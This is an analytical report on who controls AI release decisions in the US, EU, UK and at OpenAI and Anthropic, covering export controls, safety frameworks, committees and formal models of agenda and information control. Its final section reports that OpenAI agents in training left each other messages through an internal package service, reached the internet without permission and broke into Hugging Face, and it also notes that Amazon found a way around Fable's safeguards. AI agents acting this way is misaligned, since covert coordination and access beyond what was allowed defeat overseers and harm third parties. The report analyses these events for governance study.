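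Sources disagree about the Force's legal origin. ExecutiveGov reported that an executive order of 29 September directed its formation. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) says the order only replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents, and dates the Force to Trump's announcement five days later. STL.News' version seems more likely, because El Cronista describes the order in the same way. Citing the order as the Force's legal basis would require finding the sentence in it that creates the Force.

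Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that Congress has not authorized the initiative, according to Hindustan Times. Authorization would matter a lot if the Force began to give companies orders, but it matters little for a group that only writes a report, since presidents can ask their own officials for advice. On the evidence so far, Clayton's group proposes policy and is building a way to monitor companies, while approval stays with the president and enforcement with the agencies, so the arrangement falls short of concentration as defined earlier.

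### What became of government review before release

In early May 2026, the New York Times reported that the White House was considering an order under which the government would examine new models before companies released them. Who would have done so changed from one version to the next:

- One option put the National Security Agency (NSA, the country's electronic spying agency), the national cyber director's office and the director of national intelligence in charge of the review. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, pointed out that a poor result would not necessarily have blocked a release.
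- A different proposal gave the Pentagon the job of evaluating models that federal, state and local governments use, as Gökmen (2026), in *Trump administration seeks safety review for new AI models*, reported.
- A draft from 20 May had several layers of review and asked companies to share models at least 90 days before public release, according to Gokmen (2026), in *Trump administration to release executive order on AI security*.

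Trump's supporters disagreed about how strictly the government should regulate AI. Freifeld and colleagues described populist activists who wanted dangerous models to need government approval before release, while Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen resisted mandatory requirements.

The order that Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), was closer to what Sacks wanted. It gave the heads of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. A model is covered if its hacking abilities pass a threshold that the government sets through classified tests.

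The order gives the right to make "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult several other officials. The phrase follows a clause about where to set the threshold, so the director clearly decides that. The director presumably also rules on each model, though the wording doesn't quite settle it. The order gives nobody, including the director, a veto over release. Developers take part by choice, and the section on testing expressly does not authorize any mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

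Officials finalised the framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, also reported that many details were confidential. Outsiders can therefore identify who designed the process but not who gives final approval.

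The ban on mandatory licensing limits only what officials may do under one section of the order. A later section preserves any authority that agencies already have in law. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used authority of this kind to force two models off the market.

### The Commerce Department's letter

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, the restriction covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

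*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had prompted the letter by finding a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

Commerce calls this an "is-informed" letter, because it informs one company that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often sent such letters to companies selling chips to China and doesn't publish them. Without Anthropic's announcement, the public might have noticed only that two models had disappeared. A chart of American decision rights may therefore miss restrictions that recipients haven't disclosed.

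According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the letter was to stay in force until the department's export-control bureau revised or withdrew it. On 26 June, Lutnick let some partners use Mythos, writing "I have determined that appropriate safeguards are in place", as quoted in Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June and publicly described the previous two weeks' work as an effort to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

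Anthropic's promises in return included working with the government on releases of Mythos, Fable "and future models", according to Lutnick's letter in Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. A restriction on two models thereby gave the department a continuing say over later ones.

In this episode, one department imposed the restriction, judged the safeguards and removed the restriction. This is about as close as the American chart comes to a single decider. But it was only one episode, and Lutnick also wrote of ensuring "alignment across the US Government", so other offices were probably involved. It is unclear from his signature whether he or the White House made the decision.

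#### How firm the legal basis is

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation about foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown doubts that these authorize his action. The Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had also held that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology or code, is not an export. A bill before Congress would extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that some legislators believe the department doesn't yet have that power.

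An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a court to strike down the directive. Since Commerce withdrew the controls within three weeks, a judge may never have to rule on them. The department would then keep a power that no court has confirmed or rejected, and companies would have to decide whether to test it.

In June, OpenAI held back a full public launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners. The request came while a competitor's models were under export controls. No published order backed it, so a chart of formal rights would show the decision as OpenAI's own. According to Gold, OpenAI complied but said that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default.

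#### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Commerce Department also houses the government's main civilian testing body for AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center works through voluntary agreements, which by May 2026 covered Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Hatheway reported. It can examine a model and report its findings to the company or the secretary, but it has no evident right to delay a release.

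The June order gave the centre no decision right either. Its parent institute's only role in the order is as a channel for the three lead departments to consult Commerce, and the NSA makes the determination. Industry sources had already told the New York Times that the centre was "sidelined". Lutnick therefore had strong formal authority through his export-control bureau that year, while his department's AI testers had very little.

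### The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies

The Pentagon has power over AI companies largely because it is their customer. In February 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic to remove its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance or lose a $200 million contract, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026). Anthropic refused. Trump then told every federal agency to give up Anthropic's products. The Pentagon also gave the company the label "supply chain risk", which it had previously reserved for foreign adversaries.

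Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that could in theory compel a company to hand over its technology. This threat belongs in the notes to a chart rather than the chart itself, because nobody has established that the law grants this power.

Hegseth or Trump could withdraw the label, or a court could overturn it. Anthropic sued, and one federal judge called the label "Orwellian", but in April an appeals court denied a motion by the company. Geo News reported in July that a judge had thrown out the directive while Anthropic was still pursuing its case. It is too early to tell whether the power to apply the label will survive.

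The June order suggests that Clayton does not control the NSA's ruling on which models are covered, although the NSA belongs both to the Pentagon and to the intelligence community he heads. The order assigns the work to the Defense Secretary "through the Director of NSA" and does not list Clayton's intelligence post among the officials whom the NSA director must consult. Clayton might still sway the ruling through his influence over intelligence budgets or his access to Trump, but that would be real rather than formal authority, and an investigator would need evidence of it.

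### The European Commission and its AI Office

Decision rights are easier to chart in the EU because one statute, the AI Act, assigns most of them. The Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, exclusive power to enforce its duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties did.

The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't require providers to get the Commission's permission before releasing a model. Like Lutnick's letter, the strongest of these powers can take a model off the market after customers have it, but a statute explicitly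 grants the Commission this power.

The AI Office does most of the technical work, but the Act defines it as a function of the Commission and treats every reference to the office as a reference to the Commission. The office is therefore not an independent regulator, and the decision right belongs to the 27 commissioners. They decide by majority when they act together, and can authorise one commissioner or a senior official to adopt some measures for them. Outsiders can check the signature on each decision to see which route it took.

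Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The provider can then go to the EU's courts, which can annul the decision and can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. No single national government can reverse the decision. These rules make it harder for one person to act alone than it was for Lutnick in June, but they also slow the process, which could be a serious weakness if a dangerous model were already in use.

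The AI Office could still have real authority if the commissioners routinely sign whatever it drafts. By early December 2026, the enforcement powers had applied for only about four months, which is too short a time to know whether they do.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests advanced models, sometimes before release. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced its launch as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and ministers renamed it in February 2025. No Act of Parliament appears to have created it or given it powers of its own.

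British ministers can set up a research unit inside a department without legislation, as long as its work doesn't require legal force. They can close it or change its task just as easily. Companies give the institute access to unreleased models by agreement, and they would break no law governing the institute if they declined.

The institute's staff decide what to conclude from their tests, subject to the minister who runs the department. Neither they nor the minister can order a company to delay a release because of a bad result. The minister could ask, as the White House asked OpenAI, although a company might find it easier to refuse a government that cannot back its request with an export order.

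### Three kinds of power

The table separates what each office can do by law, what someone with authority has assigned to it, and what it might obtain by persuading a president or prime minister. An entry in the access column means only that the office has an opportunity to persuade, and it may never have changed a decision.

| Office | Power in law | Power by delegation | Power by access to the head of government | Who can reverse its decisions |
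|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Secretary | Export licences, with disputed reach over AI models | None needed; the export-control bureau acts under the secretary | Cabinet member | The secretary, by a new letter; the president; courts |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None evident | Tests models for Commerce under voluntary agreements | Only through the secretary | Commerce Secretary |
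| US Defense Secretary | Contracts; the "supply chain risk" label, disputed in court | Shares the design of the voluntary testing framework | Cabinet member and member of the Force | The secretary; the president; courts |
| NSA director | None evident over releases | Sets the threshold for covered models | Mainly through the Defense Secretary | The president |
| White House AI adviser under Sacks | None evident | Co-chaired an advisory council | Adviser to the president | The president |
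| Clayton and the Super Intelligence Force | Clayton's intelligence powers; none for the Force | Studies, coordinates and recommends under its charter | Reports to the president and chief of staff | The president |
| European Commission | Information requests, evaluations, recalls and fines | None needed | Its president leads the EU's executive | The Commission; EU courts |
| EU AI Office | None separate from the Commission's | Does the Commission's technical and supervisory work | Through the responsible commissioner | The Commission |
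| UK AI Security Institute | None evident | Tests and advises for its department | Through the minister | The minister |

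## How control is gained through posts, reporting lines and rules

An executive can gain control of a decision without anyone changing the clause that assigns it. She can choose the people who check her, take over the team that tests her products, or rewrite the rule on when she needs someone else's approval. In government, a president can place a coordinator above several agencies, and a minister can use an old law for a new purpose. These moves can also have ordinary reasons, so a move alone is weak evidence that someone was seeking control. Stronger evidence comes from what the move changed, when it happened, and whether the person who gained from it also ordered it.

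### Choosing the people who check

An executive who appoints her own reviewers can start with people who share her views, then fill each vacancy as terms end and members take other jobs. After a few years, every member owes their seat to her, even though the body's name and powers haven't changed.

OpenAI's board announced a Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024. Its first task was to spend 90 days assessing the company's safety processes and then advise the full board. OpenAI (2025) later described the committee's job as overseeing major model releases. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor (the board's chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman (the chief executive). The other five members were senior employees, including the chief scientist and the head of preparedness, who ran the testing for catastrophic risks. Altman and people who worked for him therefore held six of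 the nine seats on a committee assessing processes for which he was responsible.

This let Altman help write the assessment that the other directors would rely on, but it did not give him a right of approval, because the committee only made recommendations.

The arrangement lasted less than four months. On 16 September 2024 OpenAI announced that the committee would become an independent body of the board. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor who had joined the board in August, became its chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and the retired general Paul Nakasone. Altman, Taylor and the employees left the committee. OpenAI said the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee kept its name, so a chart with only the name would not have shown the conflict of interest or its correction.

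OpenAI may have given employees seats on the first version of the committee simply because the outside directors knew little about how the company tested its models and needed people who did. That would be a good reason for the employees to attend meetings but a weaker one for making them members, since they could have supplied the same knowledge as witnesses.

OpenAI's chief executive or a designee still appoints the Safety Advisory Group, as under the first Preparedness Framework, adopted in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). That version also called for consulting the board on appointments. Membership was to rotate every year, though leadership could reappoint people for continuity.

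Rotating members brings in fresh views, which is OpenAI's stated reason for doing it. It also lets leadership remove a critic by letting a term run out, which leaves no dismissal for an outsider to find. An outsider could instead look for evidence in successive membership lists that give each person's joining date, leaving date and manager. A single critic's departure could have many causes, but three such departures within weeks of unwelcome recommendations would be hard to explain by rotation.

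### Putting the checkers under the people they check

A reporting line determines who sets a team's budget, promotes its members and hears its complaints first. Suppose a testing team answers to one executive and a research team to another. If they disagree about whether a model is safe enough, one of the executives has to take the dispute to the chief executive, and other people learn of it. If both teams answer to the same executive, she can settle the dispute herself and decide which safety objections go further, even though the rules on who approves a release have not changed.

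OpenAI made such a change in July 2026, when it placed its safety department under Mia Glaese, whose post was enlarged to vice president of research and safety. According to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, OpenAI told staff in an internal memo that Johannes Heidecke, the head of the department, was leaving. Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the merger would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development, product design and launch decisions.

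Chen's reason is serious because safety staff who first see a model when it is finished can do little except approve or delay it, and by then a launch date exists. There is also some evidence that the joint post did not simply put research first. In August, OpenAI was holding back training runs until they met stricter security requirements, and Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quoted Glaese as saying that researchers would be unable to continue their work for as long as that took. But OpenAI was then under heavy public scrutiny after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so the pause is weak evidence of how Glaese would settle a disagreement in an ordinary month. Better evidence would be the number of safety objections that reached the Safety Advisory Group before and after July.

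A second change from the same month is in dispute. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin updated the article a day later with the company's reply that the team remains. The two claims may conflict less than they seem to, because a company can spread a team's members across other groups and keep the team's name and its head. Yeniçağ reported that the post of head of preparedness still exists. An organisation chart showing who writes the test reports that go to the advisory group, and who decides whether those people are promoted, would settle the matter better than either statement.

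A post can also lose its force when it has no permanent holder. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI reassigned its head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, in mid-2024, while he was a member of the board's safety committee. Two other executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, then oversaw the work. Weng left the company, and Quiñonero Candela moved to recruiting in 2025, after which the role had no dedicated permanent head. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised it at a salary of $550,000 plus equity. Nothing in this account suggests that anyone left the post empty to weaken it, and the high salary suggests the opposite. But somebody had to decide what the team worked on in the meantime, and the framework does not identify who did.

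Job advertisements are useful evidence of this mechanism because they often name the post's manager. Useful evidence also comes from changes in job titles and from internal memos that reach the press.

### Rewriting the rule

A company can also shift control by amending its safety framework. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the clause on who makes the final decision has barely changed, and the important edits are in the clauses around it.

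#### OpenAI, 2023 and 2025

| Question | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the final decision | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive or designee |
| Who can reverse it | Board | Board |
| Limit on releases | Only models rated "medium" risk or lower after precautions | Models with "High" capability need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
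| What directors receive | Monthly reports, and every case the advisory group sends to leadership, without having to ask | The board's safety committee has "visibility into processes" and can demand reports |
| Outside checks on test results | Independent audits, on a schedule set by the advisory group or at the request of leadership or the board | Outside evaluation when OpenAI judges that a release warrants it and it is feasible |
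| What employees see | Reports and decisions, with redactions | A summary, on request |

The chief executive has the same formal authority in both columns, and the board can still overrule him. But the board now seems to get less of the information it would need to do so in time. In 2023 the directors were to get the papers automatically. They could also order an outside audit, a choice that the 2025 sections on outside testing leave to the company.

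The limit on releases has changed more subtly. In 2023, OpenAI could not release a model to customers if it remained above "medium" risk. In 2025 the company dropped the ratings "low" and "medium", saying it had not used them operationally. That explanation does not quite fit the earlier rule, which made "medium" the ceiling for releases. The test is now whether safeguards reduce the risk enough. The Safety Advisory Group assesses this and the chief executive decides. The two rules differ less than they may seem to, because rating a model "medium" in 2023 also took judgment, and leadership made the final decision on the rating.

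The new version also covers fewer dangers. A model's ability to persuade people was one of four tracked risks in 2023. OpenAI removed it in 2025, saying that it did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm and needed society-wide solutions. The company still has rules against political manipulation, but a model that is dangerous only because it is persuasive no longer needs a recommendation from the advisory group. Narrowing a rule's scope can therefore take decisions away from a reviewing body even when its formal powers stay the same.

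OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the new version would focus on the risks that matter most and give clearer guidance on how the company evaluates and governs them. This is partly fair, because the 2025 text assigns the advisory group several decisions that the 2023 text left vague, such as whether a doubtful case falls under the framework at all. Much of the text still dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal, and the six questions in the table are a reasonable place to start when the planned rewrite appears.

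#### Anthropic, from version 2.2 to version 3.4

| Question | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Changes by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides to go ahead | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same | None |
| When the board and Trust hear of it | Before the company moves forward | Promptly after approval | Regular briefings for the Trust as well |
| If required safeguards are missing | The company restricts release and further training | A duty to delay only in two situations that depend on competitors | Anthropic states that it may pause in other cases |
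| If rivals' weaker safeguards are the reason to proceed | The company may lower its own requirements | Board and Trust must both approve if this plays a major role | None |
| Outside review | Anthropic seeks expert input | Compulsory for heavily redacted reports on the most capable models | The Trust can request a review and must approve the reviewers |
| Who inside sees the risk reports | Summaries for most staff | Unredacted reports for all staff with regular clearance | Unredacted reports for at least 200 employees, lightly redacted ones for the rest |

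Outside approval grew in one respect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) allowed the company to lower its requirements because of a reckless competitor, in a footnote to the clause on changing the policy. Together, the footnote and the clause suggest that the board would have had to approve such a step and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust would only have been consulted. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gave the Trust its own power of approval. Employees also gained a way to report breaches of the policy to an executive outside the Responsible Scaling Officer's chain of command, and the board now gets a quarterly update on all such reports, whether or not they prove correct.

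The board and the Trust lost their advance notice. Under version 2.2, the company gave them its decision and the evidence before acting. They had no veto, but directors could object to a release while it could still be delayed.

The larger loss was the commitment to stop. Under version 2.2, if the chief executive and the officer could not show that the required safeguards were in place, Anthropic had to restrict the model and pause the training of anything equally capable. Version 3.0 has no such general duty. The same two people sign in both versions, but in February 2026 they gained the choice of whether to stop.

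Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one careful company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, accept that this problem is real. They report a second reason, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a danger threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive precautions or even a pause.

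Williams and Freund also doubt that the commitment was worth much, because they thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused and because the footnote about competitors had made every promise conditional. Their first reaction to the new policy was negative, but they came to see it more favourably, mainly because of the risk reports. They would still have liked more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as a requirement that the board approve any model above a certain capability level before its release. They seem right to want this. The collective action problem explains why a company might refuse to pause alone, but a vote of its own directors would delay it little relative to competitors.

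Version 2.2 required the board to approve any change after consulting the Trust, so the directors presumably agreed to receive their notice later. There is no sign that the chief executive imposed the rewrite alone.

The main evidence of this mechanism is in change logs and marked-up copies, which need checking against the text. For 2 April 2026, Anthropic's website lists two minor clarifications and some style edits. The log inside Anthropic's policy document lists a third change for the same date, on how the company uses internal feedback on its risk reports. The clause previously committed Anthropic to getting comments from "separate internal reviewers", but now commits it only to soliciting internal feedback. The edit may change nothing in practice, but it removed the word "separate", which had kept people from reviewing their own reports.

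Williams and Freund's summary is careful but can mislead readers about this condition. They write that the board and the Trust must approve a report if the decision rests "partly" on a comparison with competitors, but they leave out the requirement that the comparison play a major role.

Approvals can be removed for practical reasons. When Anthropic introduced version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it stopped asking the board to approve its tests in advance, because the most accurate tests changed too often for that to work. This reason is hard to object to, but the change still took a decision away from the board.

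### Adding a coordinator above the agencies

Presidents often respond to an urgent problem by appointing a "czar", an informal title for a White House official who coordinates policy on one subject. Control can move to such a post in small steps. The coordinator calls the meetings, then asks to see drafts before they circulate, and then agencies start clearing their plans with the coordinator before acting. The agency heads still sign the plans, but the coordinator has the real authority if they sign whatever the coordinator sends back.

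*The Politicized Presidency* (1985), by the political scientist Terry Moe, is the classic account of why presidents bring decisions into the White House and fill the agencies with loyal appointees. Voters hold a president responsible for almost everything, but the agencies have their own expertise, habits and allies in Congress. Moe argues that this gives every president, regardless of party or personality, a reason to take more control. He explains the incentive but does not establish how often presidents act on it.

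Andrew Rudalevige tested this in *Managing the President's Program* (2002) on a sample of proposals that presidents sent to Congress between 1949 and 1996. He found that presidents centralised when that was the easier way to get the information they needed, with no steady drift towards the White House. White House staff tended to take over proposals that were new or involved several departments, while departments tended to keep the technically complex ones. Proposals drafted in the White House also did worse in Congress.

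Rudalevige studied legislation, so his results may not apply to decisions about a single company or product. They suggest that AI policy favours the White House because the subject is new and involves many departments, but also favours the departments because it is highly technical. The order Trump signed in June 2026 is fairly consistent with both, since White House staff reportedly put it together and the technical threshold went to the National Security Agency.

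Mitchel Sollenberger and Mark Rozell are more alarmed. In *The President's Czars* (2012), they define a czar as an official who makes final decisions, for example over budgets or binding rules, without Senate confirmation. They argue that such posts undermine Congress, which cannot easily question or remove the people in them. Their definition is a good test because it excludes many officials whom newspapers call czars. Based on the documents described earlier, it would exclude both David Sacks and Jay Clayton in their roles as AI coordinators.

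Tom Ridge's two homeland security posts show when a coordinator gains real authority. After the attacks of September 2001, George W. Bush made Ridge his homeland security adviser. Ridge had an office near the president and a broad mandate under an executive order, but no control over the budgets or staff of the agencies he was supposed to coordinate. When he proposed merging several border agencies, the departments that ran them resisted and the plan stalled. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, and Ridge became its first secretary, with authority set by statute and confirmation by the Senate.

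Carol Browner, Barack Obama's coordinator for energy and climate, had no more legal power than Ridge. In 2009 she brokered an agreement on car emissions between carmakers, California and two federal agencies. The agencies then issued the rules under their own legal authority. Browner appears to have succeeded because everyone believed she spoke for the president and because the agencies wanted roughly the same outcome. Mary Nichols, California's negotiator, told the New York Times that the participants put nothing in writing.

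As Nichols's remark suggests, the agencies signed the rules, but the negotiations that shaped them left almost no record. An investigator can still check calendars and visitor logs, or compare an agency's draft from before the coordinator's meetings with the text it finally issued. If the agency's own position survives in the final text, the coordinator probably only coordinated, which somebody needs to do when four departments work on one problem.

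### Using an old power for a new purpose

An official who lacks the authority to decide a question may still be able to force a decision by using a different power to put pressure on the other side. The official applies a broadly worded statute, one that courts supervise little, to a case its drafters never considered, then offers to withdraw the action in exchange for the desired concession. The other side may give in long before a judge rules. The Commerce Department's export-control letter of June 2026 worked this way, and within three weeks Anthropic had promised to cooperate on future models.

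Anthropic did not give in to the Pentagon, and their dispute over who decides how the military can use Anthropic's models led to court rulings. Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons gave a private company a veto over some military uses of its models, and Hegseth wanted the right to use them for any lawful purpose. He announced the "supply chain risk" designation on 27 February 2026, the same day as Trump's order to the agencies, although he could have ended the contract and bought from another company.

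The Pentagon relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code lets the head of a defence agency exclude a supplier from contracts for sensitive systems. It defines the relevant risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert such a system. Before using this power, the secretary must obtain a recommendation from senior officials based on a risk assessment, and determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Section 4713 of Title 41 gives agencies a similar power over purchases of information technology, and challenges to its use go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington.

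Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts, which ruled differently. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March against the designation under section 3252 and against Trump's order to the agencies. She found that Anthropic was likely to show that the government had exceeded the statute, which concerns covert sabotage and not open disagreement over contract terms. She also thought it likely that the government had skipped required steps, denied the company a fair chance to respond and punished it for criticising the Pentagon in public. She reasoned that if the military distrusted Claude, it could simply stop using it.

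On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under section 4713 while it considered the case. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer harm, but gave more weight to the military's control over its own technology during a conflict. They did not decide whether the designation was lawful. Neither ruling was final, but together they established that Hegseth and Trump made the decisions and that one judge considered the legal basis for them weak.

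Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February, and the formal notice reached Anthropic several days later. When a statute requires an assessment before a decision, announcing the decision before the paperwork suggests that officials wrote the assessment to support a choice they had already made. Other signs of this mechanism are a statute that nobody has used against this kind of target before, and an offer to lift the measure in exchange for something unrelated to the statute.

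The Pentagon has a respectable argument that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how to use the armed forces within the law. A supplier might also interfere with its software during an operation it objects to, though Anthropic denied that it could do this once a model was running on the military's own systems. The first use of an old law is not suspicious in itself either, since existing laws predate the models they now have to cover. But the Pentagon's argument supports choosing another supplier much more than it supports giving Anthropic a label meant for saboteurs, which also threatened its business with other government contractors.

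## How control is gained through agendas, information and deadlines

An office can also gain control without any change to posts, reporting lines or written rules. It can choose which options reach the people who vote, know more than they do, or send them the papers the night before the meeting. These things also happen innocently in busy organisations, so deliberate use of them is harder to prove than a dismissal or a rewritten clause.

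### Choosing what comes to a vote

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal worked out how much a proposer can get from voters who are free to refuse. The proposer makes one offer, which the voters can accept or reject but not amend. If they reject it, a default already known to everyone takes effect. Romer and Rosenthal later applied the model to school budgets in Oregon, where spending reverted to a level fixed by state law if voters rejected a budget. In some districts that level was too low to keep the schools open, so a school board could get voters to accept more spending than they wanted.

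Suppose a safety committee thinks a new model needs six weeks of testing. The company's rule is ten weeks unless the committee approves a different period. Only the head of product can propose a different period, and she wants one week. Long tests tie up staff, so the committee dislikes too much testing as well as too little, and it cares only about how far the period is from six weeks. Two weeks and ten weeks are both four weeks away from six, so the committee is indifferent between them. The head of product therefore proposes two weeks, or a day more to break the tie, and the committee approves.

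In general, a committee that wants *c* weeks and faces a default of *d* accepts anything between *d* and 2*c* − *d*. The proposer picks the point in that range closest to what she wants. With *c* at six and the proposer still wanting one week, the result depends on the default in a surprising way:

| Default if the committee refuses | Periods the committee accepts | Period the head of product gets |
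|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1 to 11 weeks | 1 week |
| 3 weeks | 3 to 9 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 6 weeks | 6 weeks only | 6 weeks |
| 8 weeks | 4 to 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 10 weeks | 2 to 10 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 12 weeks | 0 to 12 weeks | 1 week |

A stricter default can produce less testing, because a committee that finds the default unbearable will accept almost anything else. Under a rule that forbids release without approval, reviewers who want a model released eventually may accept less thorough tests if refusal means it will never be released.

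The result depends on strong assumptions. The head of product must know what the committee wants. If she is unsure, she will probably offer three or four weeks, because the committee might refuse two and impose the full ten. The committee must also be unable to amend the proposal. Otherwise, a member will propose six weeks and she will lose her advantage. The model also assumes there is only one vote. A committee that expects to review a dozen releases could reject the first poor offer, accept ten weeks of testing, and get better offers afterwards.

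AI companies often depart from these assumptions. Reviewers deal with the same product teams several times a year and can usually send a plan back. Their preferences can also change during the tests, since an alarming result in week two may convince them that they need twelve weeks. (Stopping at two weeks may prevent them from finding the result that would have come in week five.)

Companies also differ in what happens when reviewers don't act. Under OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general, a release goes ahead if the nonprofit's safety committee does nothing. At Anthropic, a decision that relies heavily on marginal risk can't go ahead until the board and the Trust approve it. An investigator should therefore find out who wrote the options and what would have happened if the reviewers had refused or stayed silent.

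### Knowing more than the person who signs

Aghion and Tirole's model uses probabilities to describe a superior who approves proposals she can't judge. She has formal authority over a subordinate, and the two face several possible projects. The projects look alike to anyone who hasn't studied them, and at least one would be disastrous, so nobody picks at random. The superior has probability *E* of learning what each project would do, and the subordinate has probability *e*.

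An informed superior chooses the project she prefers. If only the subordinate is informed, the superior approves his recommendation, because their interests overlap enough to make it better for her than doing nothing. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead.

The subordinate therefore chooses the project with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If *E* is 0.3 and *e* is 0.8, this is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The superior chooses it with probability 0.3, and no project goes ahead with probability 0.14. The subordinate chooses about 65% of the projects that go ahead, although he has no formal authority over any of them.

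The superior could study the projects harder, but she may have little reason to. Suppose her preferred project is worth *B* to her and the subordinate's choice is worth α*B* on average, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests agree. Being informed gains her *B*(1 − α*e*), which is only 0.28*B* when α is 0.9 and *e* is 0.8. A superior can therefore have good reason to let real authority pass to experts she trusts.

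Closer supervision also discourages the subordinate from doing research, because his research makes a difference only when the superior is uninformed. Suppose she raises her chance of being informed, *E*, from 0.3 to 0.6, and he lets his, *e*, fall from 0.8 to 0.5. His chance of settling the matter drops from 0.56 to 0.20, and the chance that neither of them is informed rises from 0.14 to 0.20.

In the model, a superior knows when she is ignorant, but a chief executive who has read a two-page summary of a test report may wrongly think she is informed. The model also treats the superior's information as independent of the subordinate's, whereas much of what an executive knows about an AI system comes from the teams whose plans she approves. Those teams can lower *E* by leaving things out. Finally, ignorance in the model means that no project goes ahead, which is the cautious result, but a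 company with a launch date may release the product anyway.

#### What OpenAI's staff knew between May and July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how knowledge of a danger can fail to reach the people with the authority to respond. In May 2026, AI agents in training at OpenAI began leaving notes for each other in Artifactory, a service that OpenAI had set up to give them software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an internal team noticed around 26 May that an agent was using Artifactory as a message board. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

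On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to a test of hacking skills and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

Artifactory crashed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator access to it. They took the service offline and closed the security holes they knew about. But the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The agents built a new message board on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the attack until 20 July.

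In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the on-call staff had real authority on 27 June over whether the test continued. They may have followed their instructions perfectly, and it is unclear from OpenAI's account of that day whether they told anyone senior. Either way, a dangerous test kept running because of a low-level judgment, and the leaders handling the July outage did not have the facts they needed to reconsider that judgment.

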